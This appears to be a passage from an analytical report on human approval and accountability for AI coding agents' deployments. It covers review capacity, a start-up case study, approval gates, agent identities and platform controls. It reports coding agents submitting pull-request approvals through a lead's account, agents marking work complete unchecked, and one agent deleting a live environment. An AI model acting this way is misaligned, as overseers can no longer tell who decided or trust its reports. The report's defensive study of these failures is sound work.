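Here $E$ stands for any person or other entity that might be responsible. The original `tax_ref` deployment fits the definition. The colleague who approved it had authority but did not see the reporting code. Whoever maintained the tax report would have recognised the column at once, but had no authority over the change. The colleague could have spent all afternoon on the pull request and still missed the report, so the vacuum did not depend on a lack of time.

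Romanchuk and Bondar focus mostly on lack of time. They compare $G$, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, with $H$, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While $G$ is no greater than $H$, reviewers can study every change. As $G$ grows, reviewers have less time for each change. Once $G$ exceeds $\tau H$, for some threshold $\tau$, they no longer have time to understand what they approve, so they rely on signals such as a green tick. The result is "ritual review", in which the reviewer still clicks approve or reject but the choice no longer depends on understanding the change.

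Romanchuk and Bondar present no measurements in the paper. They say their argument requires only that a threshold exists, not that anyone knows its value. Their argument shows that three people cannot read an unlimited number of changes, but it doesn't show that review collapses suddenly, in what they call a "phase transition". A reviewer with ten minutes instead of twenty might still catch most of the same faults, and anyone can question a plan to delete a live environment in less than a minute.

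Not every company will necessarily pass the threshold. The argument is based on the assumptions that the company values speed over careful review and requires a separate approval for each change, both of which the company can alter.

### Three reviewers and 120 changes

Suppose three reviewers each have three hours a day for reviewing, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Together they have 540 minutes, enough to review 27 changes properly. If agents produce 120 changes a day and a person must approve each one, the average review lasts 4.5 minutes. The reviewers could instead review 27 changes properly and approve the other 93 without reading them, but the platform would record 120 approvals either way.

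Now suppose that only eight of the 120 changes are irreversible. Reviewing those eight takes 160 minutes, less than a third of the team's time. The reviewers could spend twice as long on each and still have 220 minutes left.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, but they give merging and deploying in general as examples, and most merges and deployments are neither. If only irreversible changes need individual approval, $G$ falls from 120 to 8, below the team's capacity of 27. $G$ will probably also grow more slowly than the total number of changes, because a company has a limited number of columns to delete.

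The example assumes that someone has sorted the changes correctly. A deleted column is easy to recognise, but an ordinary-looking edit that sends the wrong message to every customer could end up among the 112 changes that get no full review. A person spending a minute on each of the 120 changes would need two hours to sort them, which the team would still have time for.

However, three hours a day, or 15 in the five-day week the table assumes, is generous. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier research in which open-source developers reported 6.4 hours of reviewing a week and a case study at Google found 3.2. Twenty minutes may also be too short. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), developers reviewing without AI help took 42 minutes on average, though they were reading whole programs of up to 528 lines that they had not seen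 before.

| Review time per person | Length of a review | Full reviews a day by three people | Time needed for eight irreversible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours a day | 20 minutes | 27 | 160 of 540 minutes |
| 3 hours a day | 42 minutes | 12 | 336 of 540 minutes |
| 6.4 hours a week | 20 minutes | 11 | 160 of 230 minutes |
| 3.2 hours a week | 20 minutes | 5 | 160 of 115 minutes |

If the team had as little review time as in the Google study, it could not properly review even the eight irreversible changes. A company that sorts its changes therefore also has to protect its approvers' time. Sorting becomes unavoidable at a large enough scale. On Anthropic's peak day of about 30,000 merges, spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would have required more than 3,300 people working three hours each.

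### Do more checks mean less reading?

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks after a failed deployment, as companies often do, can make the vacuum worse. Continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change, gives reviewers results that are much quicker to read than code. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time therefore shifts attention from the code to the results. Over time the team treats this as normal, reviewers rarely open the code, and $H$ falls even though the company employs as many reviewers as before.

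The closest test comes from *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They studied six large open-source projects for about a year before and after each adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated checks. They compared how often reviewers commented on production code and on test code, the code that checks it. Across all six projects, the balance between the two did not change significantly. When they left out Visual Studio Code, where fewer than 1% of review comments concerned tests, comments shifted immediately towards production code, but there was no continuing trend.

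A result that depends on leaving out one project in six is fragile. It also only partly supports the claim, because reviewers who move from test code to production code may be using their time better. Comments are an imperfect measure of reading because a satisfied reviewer may not write any.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives better evidence about attention. They planted faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them, sometimes unaided and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The median review found half the planted faults in both conditions. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42% of the faults on average, so the developers who started from them added little. They also looked less widely, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews.

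They did not save time, though. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for unaided reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a third condition, the researchers supplied a complete list of the planted faults and presented it as automated, and the median review reported all of them. Automation narrowed what the developers looked at, but a better tool helped them catch more. The ChatGPT model in the study is old, and current models would probably find more of the faults.

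*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes a larger randomised experiment at Google. In July 2023, the company gave about half its developers a tool that comments automatically on coding practices. Google detected no significant change in the time developers actively spent on reviews or in the number of exchanges between authors and reviewers. This counts against the idea that automation makes people put in less effort, although a tool that raises points to discuss may affect reviewers differently from a green tick that suggests there are none.

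Data from public repositories are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. People visibly took part in reviewing only about 16%. But in repositories that had both agent-written and human-written changes, the paper's counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to reflect the kinds of projects that use agents more than any particular neglect of agents' code.

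In those shared repositories, however, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is evidence against universal rubber-stamping, though the extra rounds may only mean the code needed more correction.

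None of these datasets can measure ritual review directly. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) points out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review are identical in GitHub's event records.

The claim that more checks widen the gap between approval and understanding is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is true, adding checks may be the right choice. A check that searched every repository for `tax_ref` would have saved the data no matter how little the approver read. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that CI makes software more correct. They worry that nobody will understand the decision well enough to answer for it, which matters most when a check misses something.

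### Blame for an approval given in 4.5 minutes

A reviewer with 4.5 minutes per change deserves little blame for missing a fault that takes 20 minutes to find, but may deserve some for approving the change anyway. If they knew they did not understand the change and could have refused without penalty, they chose to vouch for something they had not checked. If refusing would have held up the day's releases and brought a reprimand, much of that blame shifts to whoever created the pressure. Treating the reviewer as the main culprit would then make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

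Romanchuk and Bondar go further and say that responsibility "becomes structurally undefined". They argue that after an accident, the reviewer points to the passing checks, which rest on an agent's report that its work is complete, and investigators never find anyone who both authorised the change and understood it.

An investigation should also examine the decision to have three people approve 120 changes a day. Whoever made that decision had the authority to set the workload and could have seen the problem with simple arithmetic, so they deserve more of the blame than the reviewer.

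All three options in *The Responsibility Vacuum* depend on such a person. A company can limit the number of changes, make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system instead of each decision, or let software deploy by itself and accept liability as an organisation. Romanchuk and Bondar present these as alternatives, but a company can combine them. In the example, one person could be responsible for how the system handles the 112 reversible changes, while named approvers decide on the other eight.

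### An agent with the lead's account

At Bashi AI, an approval could carry a person's name even if that person had never considered the change. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session reviewed his colleagues' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted approvals through his GitHub account.

His study covers 786 pull requests. Of the 263 non-bot merges into the main branch after full enforcement began on 3 October, 71 (27%) had only such an approval. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker of agent involvement. For those 57, an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person reviewing another's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

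Between 28 September and 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and an agent submitted every one of those approvals. He discovered this by searching saved session transcripts for commands that approve or merge pull requests and matching each command to the event that followed on GitHub. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one error.

The transcripts show which session issued a command but not whose decision it carried, and the lead kept no record of that either.

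| Step | GitHub's records | Session transcripts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | The account that opened it, and sometimes an agent marker | The session that opened it | How much the agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | Any review submitted | The agent's own review | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the lead or an agent decided |
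| Submitting the approval | The account, revision and time | The session that submitted it | Nothing further |
| Merging | The account and time | Usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

The other 192 merges relied on the two engineers' approvals, and Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post. A person made that decision, but may have understood the agents' findings better than the change itself.

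Shared accounts also weaken a reassuring result from public repositories. Chung and Hassan studied 29,585 agent-related pull requests and found that automated accounts performed only 0.24% of the merges. They classified each account by its type and name, so an agent using a person's account would count as a person. Their method would therefore classify all the merges that agents made through the lead's account at Bashi AI as human. It can also understate human involvement, because a person had reviewed 33 of the 54 pull requests that automated accounts merged.

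Claude Code also mixes identities, as Bashi AI does. Farrag and Saber found that its documentation describes the agent posting replies in review discussions under its user's GitHub name, with only a label in the text to distinguish them from the user's own.

### Recomputing the gate

Manji also tested whether the gate had worked as intended, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each merge, his method works as follows:

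1. Identify the final revision of the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of that exact revision, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore approvals that the reviewer later replaced or the platform dismissed.
3. Find the latest run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge, and confirm that it finished successfully before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

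The whole test needs about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it on a schedule. It found merges without the required evidence while enforcement was off, on branches that the rule did not cover, and in a case where a tool misreported failed checks as passing. All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed, including the 71 with agent-submitted approvals, because the test checks that the right kind of approval existed at the right time and does not establish who decided to give it.

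Tying an approval to an exact revision prevents a different version from being released under that approval. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals, on about a quarter of the non-bot pull requests, because the code had changed since the approval. But 29 of those dismissals followed an update that only brought in the latest code from the main branch. One engineer said approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", so the rule can also produce approvals that are weak evidence that a person made a decision.

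The record can also misrepresent a careful human decision. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", that someone correct a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through the lead's account before anyone had made the correction.

### What one start-up can establish

The 27% comes from three people working on one repository during two weeks of full enforcement, so it is not an estimate for the industry. Manji also studied his own team. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, used AI to help analyse the data and write the paper, and managed the two engineers whose opinions he reported. No auditor has assessed his evidence.

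His position also had advantages. He had transcripts that an outsider would not have had, and he has little reason to exaggerate how many of his own approvals came from agents, because the main finding is awkward for a company that wants to pass a security audit. The case shows that every merge can satisfy a rule requiring human approval even when nobody can say how often a person decided.

Manji's main lesson is that companies should record who decided separately from which account acted. He recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people hold the credentials needed to give a valid approval. An agent's note that the lead agreed would not be independent evidence, so the decision has to come through a channel the agent cannot use.

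Separate identities are not enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The rule that counts approvals must so count only those from people. Agents should not have credentials that can change the rules they work under. He also advises teams to decide which step the gate protects, keep the evidence for that step, and put conditions in a request for changes instead of an approval.

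He also wants teams to define what an approval means. According to one engineer, an approval at Bashi AI meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. That standard is reasonable for many changes, but anyone conducting a January review would need to know that it was the one used.

These lessons are sensible but mostly untested. Only one of the eight practices on Manji's checklist was in place during the study, and agents were still using the lead's account three days after it ended. Separate identities would not solve the problem of capacity, because they could prove that the database owner clicked "approve" herself but not that she understood what she was deleting.

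### Blame when an agent clicked

If an agent approves a harmful change on its own judgement, the person whose account it used is not to blame for misjudging the change, because they never judged it. They may still be to blame for letting the agent approve changes in their name, however hard the fault was to spot. Colleagues who see the technical lead's approval may reasonably assume that an experienced engineer has reviewed the change, and take less care than they would if it were openly unreviewed.

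The lead at Bashi AI set up the arrangement himself. Suppose instead that an employer connected an agent to the database owner's account without telling her. She would deserve no blame for the approval, but the record would name her, and she might be unable to prove that she had not given it. Because the employer created that uncertainty, a fair reviewer would treat the approval as the employer's act unless the employer could show that she made the decision.

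The same uncertainty can protect a careless approver. Someone who accepted the deletion without thinking could later say that an agent had approved it, and the company could not prove otherwise.

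## How can an organisation make one person's approval count?

An approval is useful evidence in a later review only if an agent could not have given it and the approver had a fair chance to understand the change. Technical controls can largely prevent agents from giving approvals. It is harder to guarantee that the approver understands the change, but a company can give them better evidence and test whether they use it. The steps below are for changes that are hard to undo and could cause serious harm if they go wrong.

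| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort changes by consequence and reversibility | A permanent deletion went through the ordinary route |
| 2. Name an approver and a deputy | Administrators bypass the rule whenever the approver is on holiday |
| 3. Give each agent its own identity | The record names a person for something an agent did |
| 4. Keep the approver's credentials away from agents | A test agent can submit an approval that counts |
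| 5. Show the exact change, a dry run, the data affected and a tested restore | The approver can't say how many records will disappear |
| 6. Tie the approval to that version and let it expire | An altered request, or last week's, still deploys |
| 7. Release in stages, with a condition for stopping | The change reaches everyone before anyone checks the first results |
| 8. Record the reasons | Every record gives the same reason, or none |

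### Choosing the changes and the approver

An organisation first has to sort out which deployments need a person's approval, because one person can study a few a week but not hundreds. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how to run such agents, advises judging each type of action separately. Hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a password that many programs use. Jarmak would let agents earn more freedom with some actions but always require human approval for irreversible ones with wide effects. An article Jarmak cites suggests giving an agent more freedom once people accept about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but it reports no measurements to support that figure. A disaster in one change out of 2,000 would also barely affect the percentage.

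For databases, it would be enough to have a script send the database's owner any migration that drops a column, deletes rows or removes a table.

Jarmak takes four requirements for an effective overseer from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop the action, get the evidence needed to understand it, decide freely, and intend to do the job. The colleague who approved the original `tax_ref` migration could have refused it but lacked the evidence. The database owner can search every repository, and protecting the data is already part of her job, but the company must also give her time to review changes.

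An approver can lose the knowledge the role requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that industrial operators who handle only rare failures become unfamiliar with normal operation. Jarmak notes that applying this to software agents is an analogy, but it is a good reason to choose an approver who still works on the database. The approver's deputy needs the same knowledge and authority. Otherwise, when the approver is absent, the company will have to accept a delay or make an uninformed decision.

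### Keeping agents out of the decision

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The company should link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. Bashi AI had no such record when agents approved changes through the lead's account.

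Telling reviewers which code an agent wrote may also improve their review. In a 2024 laboratory study that Jarmak describes, 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them which code was machine-generated, they searched and checked more and repaired the code better, though their mental workload rose. The study used short fragments, and the label may lose its effect where agents write nearly all the code.

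IMDA also suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have. That rule is too weak for production, because it would not have restricted Amazon's Kiro agent, which had the same permissions as the engineer when it deleted a live environment. IMDA's separate advice to give agents only the access their task requires would have helped more.

A separate identity achieves little if the agent can also use the approver's account. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions and found text resembling passwords or tokens in the records of 16. Some matches may be harmless, but the researchers identified five different tokens with high confidence. The approver should therefore decide from a device or browser that no agent can control.

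The company should also test whether refusing approval stops a deployment. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval, then found that some scripts ran without it when a component was missing. A company can look for faults like this in a test environment by refusing one deployment, altering another after approval, and attempting a third with part of the approval system switched off. None of the three should reach the database.

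### What the approver sees and what the approval covers

An approver should see test results and not just the agent's summary, because an agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence. Khan and Kumar K S found 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing code. In 186 cases (58%), the work had not been checked between the edit and that claim. Much of the work may have been correct, and the classifier used to count checks made some errors.

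The approver needs the exact commands, a dry run on a recent copy of the data, a count of what will be lost, and the result of a test restore. Jarmak recommends rehearsing both a migration and its rollback on representative data. For `tax_ref`, the rehearsal must compare the values as well as the structure.

Jarmak warns that anyone can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with a tick. A better question requires specific evidence, such as which programs read the data and how someone checked. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, which tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. These methods reduced over-reliance where explanations had not, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective methods least. The experiment did not involve software deployments, but it supports having the approver answer the question before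 reading the agent's recommendation.

UT Austin's lecture slides, which recommend approving one exact effect, also describe how software can enforce this. The software computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes, and stores it with the approver's identity and an expiry time. In the slides' example, the approval lasts 15 minutes and works once. Just before carrying out the change, the software checks that the facts the approver relied on are still true, and stops if they are not.

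That last check is needed because the data can change while the code stays the same. If someone adds a report an hour after the approval and that report reads the column, the migration is unchanged, but the approver's reason for accepting it no longer holds. The 15-minute limit is an example, and a company with slow deployments may need longer.

Staging limits the damage from an error the approver missed. A company can send a message to fifty customers before sending it to all of them, or hide a column before deleting it. It should write down beforehand which results will stop the next stage, because people who want to finish may explain away bad ones. Staging cannot help with a leaked secret, because the damage happens all at once.

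After the deployment, the software should save a record comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. The approver should write her reasons for approval herself, because an agent's draft would show only the factors the agent determined she should have considered.

### A completed record for `tax_ref`

Suppose the company had followed these steps from the start. On 6 October the agent again finds no use of `tax_ref` in the main repository and prepares to drop the column. Under the rule about dropped columns, the request goes to the owner of the customer database, here called Ruth Keller, who asks one question and then refuses it.

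An agent with access to every repository then finds that the quarterly tax report uses the `tax_ref` column. The company still wants the column removed from the customer table, which dozens of programs can read. Engineers copy the tax references to a restricted table and change the report to use it. On 16 November they rename the old column `tax_ref_old`, so that any program still using `tax_ref` will fail while the data are intact. They wait for the report to run on 2 January before asking to delete anything.

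| Field | First request, 6 October | Second request, 11 January |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Drop `tax_ref`, revision `a41c` | Drop `tax_ref_old`, revision `9e07` |
| Prepared by | Agent session 1182, started by the developer | Agent session 1630, started by the developer |
| Approver and deputy | Ruth Keller; Paul Brandt | Ruth Keller; Paul Brandt |
| Dry run | Erases 48,210 values | Erases 49,036 values, all of which match the restricted table |
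| Restore test | None | An engineer restored the column and its values in 35 minutes |
| Approver's question | Which programs outside the main repository read this column, and how do you know? | Has anything read the old column since we renamed it? |
| Answer | The agent searched only the main repository | No. The database log has no reads since 16 November, and the January tax report ran correctly |
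| Decision | **Refused** | **Approved** at 10:05, expiring at 10:20 |
| Approver's reason | Nobody has checked the reporting code, and we can't restore the data | The report no longer needs the column, and fewer programs should be able to read tax references |
| Condition for stopping | Not applicable | Stop if the count differs from the dry run or the log shows a new read |
| After deployment | Not deployed | Erased 49,036 values at 10:12; encrypted copy kept until 30 April, after the next tax report |

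Keller could refuse the first request without knowing about the tax report, because it was enough to know that other repositories existed and that nobody had searched them. Her refusal would have been right even if the search had found nothing, because the company would otherwise have deleted the data on an untested assumption.

### What deployment platforms can enforce

Code-hosting platforms can hold a deployment until someone approves it. The table compares GitHub's *Deployments and environments* with GitLab's *Deployment approvals*.

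| Control | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | One, from a list of up to six people or teams | One or more, under rules the company sets |
| Approving a deployment you started | Allowed unless the company forbids it | Forbidden unless the company allows it |
| Administrators | Can bypass the rules unless the company prevents it | Can approve or reject any deployment |
| Written reason | Optional | Optional |
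| After approval | The job goes ahead once any other rules are met | Someone must start the job manually |

GitHub's most useful protection stops a deployment job from reading the production environment's secrets, such as a database password, until a reviewer approves the job. This works only if the agent cannot find the same secrets somewhere else. GitHub also warns that jobs on a company's own machines do not run in isolated containers.

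GitHub's list suits an approver and a deputy because either can approve a deployment, but it cannot require both to approve. If the company lists a team, any member can approve. In private repositories, the feature requires an Enterprise plan, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A GitHub wait timer can delay a deployment for at most 30 days, so it could not have held the deletion from October until the January tax report. The company would need a separate request for the final step, as in the completed record.

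A careful choice of approver can also be undone when people leave the company. According to one version of GitLab's documentation, if the only approver's account is permanently deleted, the rule passes to anyone with the Maintainer role or above. The deployment would still need approval, but nobody would have chosen the approver. Microsoft's Azure Pipelines can prevent people from approving their own deployments and lets a company write instructions for approvers. Those instructions would be a good place for Keller's question.

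The rules for pull requests are separate, and an administrator can loosen them. GitHub prevents the person who asked its Copilot agent for a change from approving the resulting pull request. But if a company turns on approvals from Copilot's review agent, they count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can limit these approvals to certain file paths, so the company should exclude the folder that holds its migrations. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators allow the coding agent's automated jobs to run without a person's approval, even though those jobs may have access to secrets.

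### Signed records of an agent's work

Kainan and Hershman's proposed format, Agentic Process Evidence, addresses a gap that these platforms leave, which is how a change came about. It works as follows:

1. A collector outside the agent's control saves a log of each session.
2. When the work becomes a commit, a saved change in the repository's history, software identifies every session that edited the code and computes a digest of each log.
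3. The software signs a statement that links those digests to the commit and lists the models, the tools, an accountable owner and any human reviewers.
4. Before a merge or deployment, a gate checks the signature, the commit and the logs, and blocks the change if anything is missing.

If the company had kept these logs, reviewers in January could have gone straight from the commit to the search that covered one repository. The format would also let the company find every change made with a tool that turned out to be compromised.

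Kainan and Hershman require an owner in every statement but make reviewers optional. In their example of a developer working with an agent, the same person is both owner and reviewer, so a record can be complete without a second person's review. In two other examples, the owner is a team's email address. People investigating an incident need a person to question, so a company that adopted the format would need its own rule that the owner must be a person.

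A valid signature shows that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the claims are true, that the collector captured every session, or that a reviewer understood the change. It also cannot prevent someone from deleting the record.

The gate would probably have let the original deletion through, because a simple check would have found a named owner and an approved model. Kainan and Hershman also propose having a model compare the logs with rules written in ordinary language. That could have caught the narrow search, but only if someone had already written a rule requiring agents to search every repository.

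Both authors work at JFrog, which sells registries for storing software, and their design needs one. Their paper describes the components but reports no results from running the system. The signing methods are established, so the records are probably feasible, but there is no evidence yet that they prevent accidents or make reviews more reliable.

### Approving each change, or owning a batch or a service

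Approving each change individually makes it clearest why a particular deployment went ahead, but takes the most time. For reversible changes, a company can instead make one person responsible for a batch. In the earlier example of a team with 120 changes a day, one person could take responsibility for the 112 reversible ones by checking the test results, reading a sample and rolling back anything that fails.

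*Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from Jira's vendor, Atlassian, recommends sampling when a team cannot review everything. A 10% sample of the 112 daily changes would be about 11, and would have a one-in-ten chance of including any particular faulty change. Sampling is a good way to measure quality over several months but gives poor protection against a permanent deletion, so the company must remove irreversible changes from the batch before sampling.

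The owner of a whole service is accountable for how it behaves, whoever or whatever changed it. This role is closest to the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment. The owner of the customer database, for example, can pay for backups, restrict tokens and decide which changes need approval. The owner is also responsible for accidents that never reach an approval gate, like the one at PocketOS. But an owner may be unable to explain a particular change among thousands.

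Service ownership is the best foundation, with individual approval added for irreversible changes. Keller's approval counts for more because she is both the service owner and the approver. She could refuse the deletion and also order the search, the restore test and the move to a restricted table. An approver who couldn't order that work could only keep refusing until somebody else did it.

### Singapore's guidance on human accountability

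Singapore announced its framework at Davos in January, according to the digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June. The framework is guidance for organisations, not law.

IMDA says that organisations using agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should state what outside suppliers must do. At PwC Singapore, for example, a "use case owner" is responsible for the proper use of a report-writing system, while subject specialists approve its drafts. This resembles separating ownership of a service from individual approval.

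IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, and when an agent behaves unusually. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring whoever approves or rejects them to justify the decision in writing. If nobody can reach an approver, the system should refuse the action by default.

IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. The pull request for `tax_ref` was short, but it needed one more line saying that nobody had searched the other repositories.

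To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These measures suit frequent decisions better than rare ones. If an approver reviews ten deployments a month and one in 450 is harmful, she would see a harmful one about once every four years, so she might refuse nothing for years and be right each time. She might also approve a deployment in two minutes because she spent an hour studying the dry run the day before. An organisation could test her better by planting harmful changes that the system will never carry out.

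The framework's case studies on human oversight describe what companies do but give no figures for the mistakes people caught. One of them, Tencent's CodeBuddy, conflicts with the advice to let approvals expire, because a user's approval of a shell command can become permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. This arrangement is reasonable for routine commands but too broad for deleting production data.

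### Does naming a person conflict with blameless reviews?

Many software companies hold blameless incident reviews, which look for weaknesses in the system and avoid punishing people for honest mistakes, so that staff will speak openly. Recording one person's name against a deployment could discourage that openness. An approver who fears punishment may refuse safe changes, write reasons that protect herself, or hide what she overlooked.

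The people running a blameless review still need to know whom to ask, for example about what a restore test covered. The company can promise not to discipline the approver for an honest answer and still change the test, give her more time or move the decision to someone better placed to make it.

An approver can still become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. To prevent this, Jarmak advises companies either to give the role the necessary access, authority, tools and time, or to move the responsibility to someone who has them. The approval record helps reviewers assign responsibility fairly because it preserves what the approver saw and asked.

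Some conflict remains, because Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences, and a company that promises no consequences at all keeps only answerability. The company should say in advance which conduct the promise does not cover, such as falsifying a record or knowingly letting an agent use the approver's account, and should handle discipline separately from the incident review. A company cannot make promises for a court or regulator, so approvers in regulated industries may still have reason to be guarded.

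### How well tested are these practices?

Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and graded the evidence for each recommendation. The chapter on agents' freedom, labels, approval gates and accountability rests on seven items. Jarmak rates two of them as strong, but neither tested whether an approval gate prevents harm. One is the laboratory study of labels, and the other found that developers' poor understanding of what agents were doing limited how much automation they would accept.

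Jarmak found no strong evidence that human gates work or that matching responsibility to control improves results. The four requirements for an overseer come from a framework that nobody has validated as a general test. A 2022 study compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Approving code may be easier, since a reviewer can run tests and delay the change, but this is inferred rather than measured.

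There is better evidence for concentrating reviewers' attention on selected cases. Jarmak describes a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases that a monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The study tested oversight of agents that were hiding misbehaviour, not approval of production deployments. It supports sorting changes before asking for approval, but not any particular way of sorting them.

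None of these studies compares companies that name an approver for irreversible deployments with companies that don't. A company can get some evidence itself by planting one harmful change a month. If the approver catches nine out of twelve in a year, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 43% to 95%. Even 43% is above the 23% needed to break even in the earlier cost example. If she catches only two, the company should change what she sees or how much time she has, and test again before relying on her approval.
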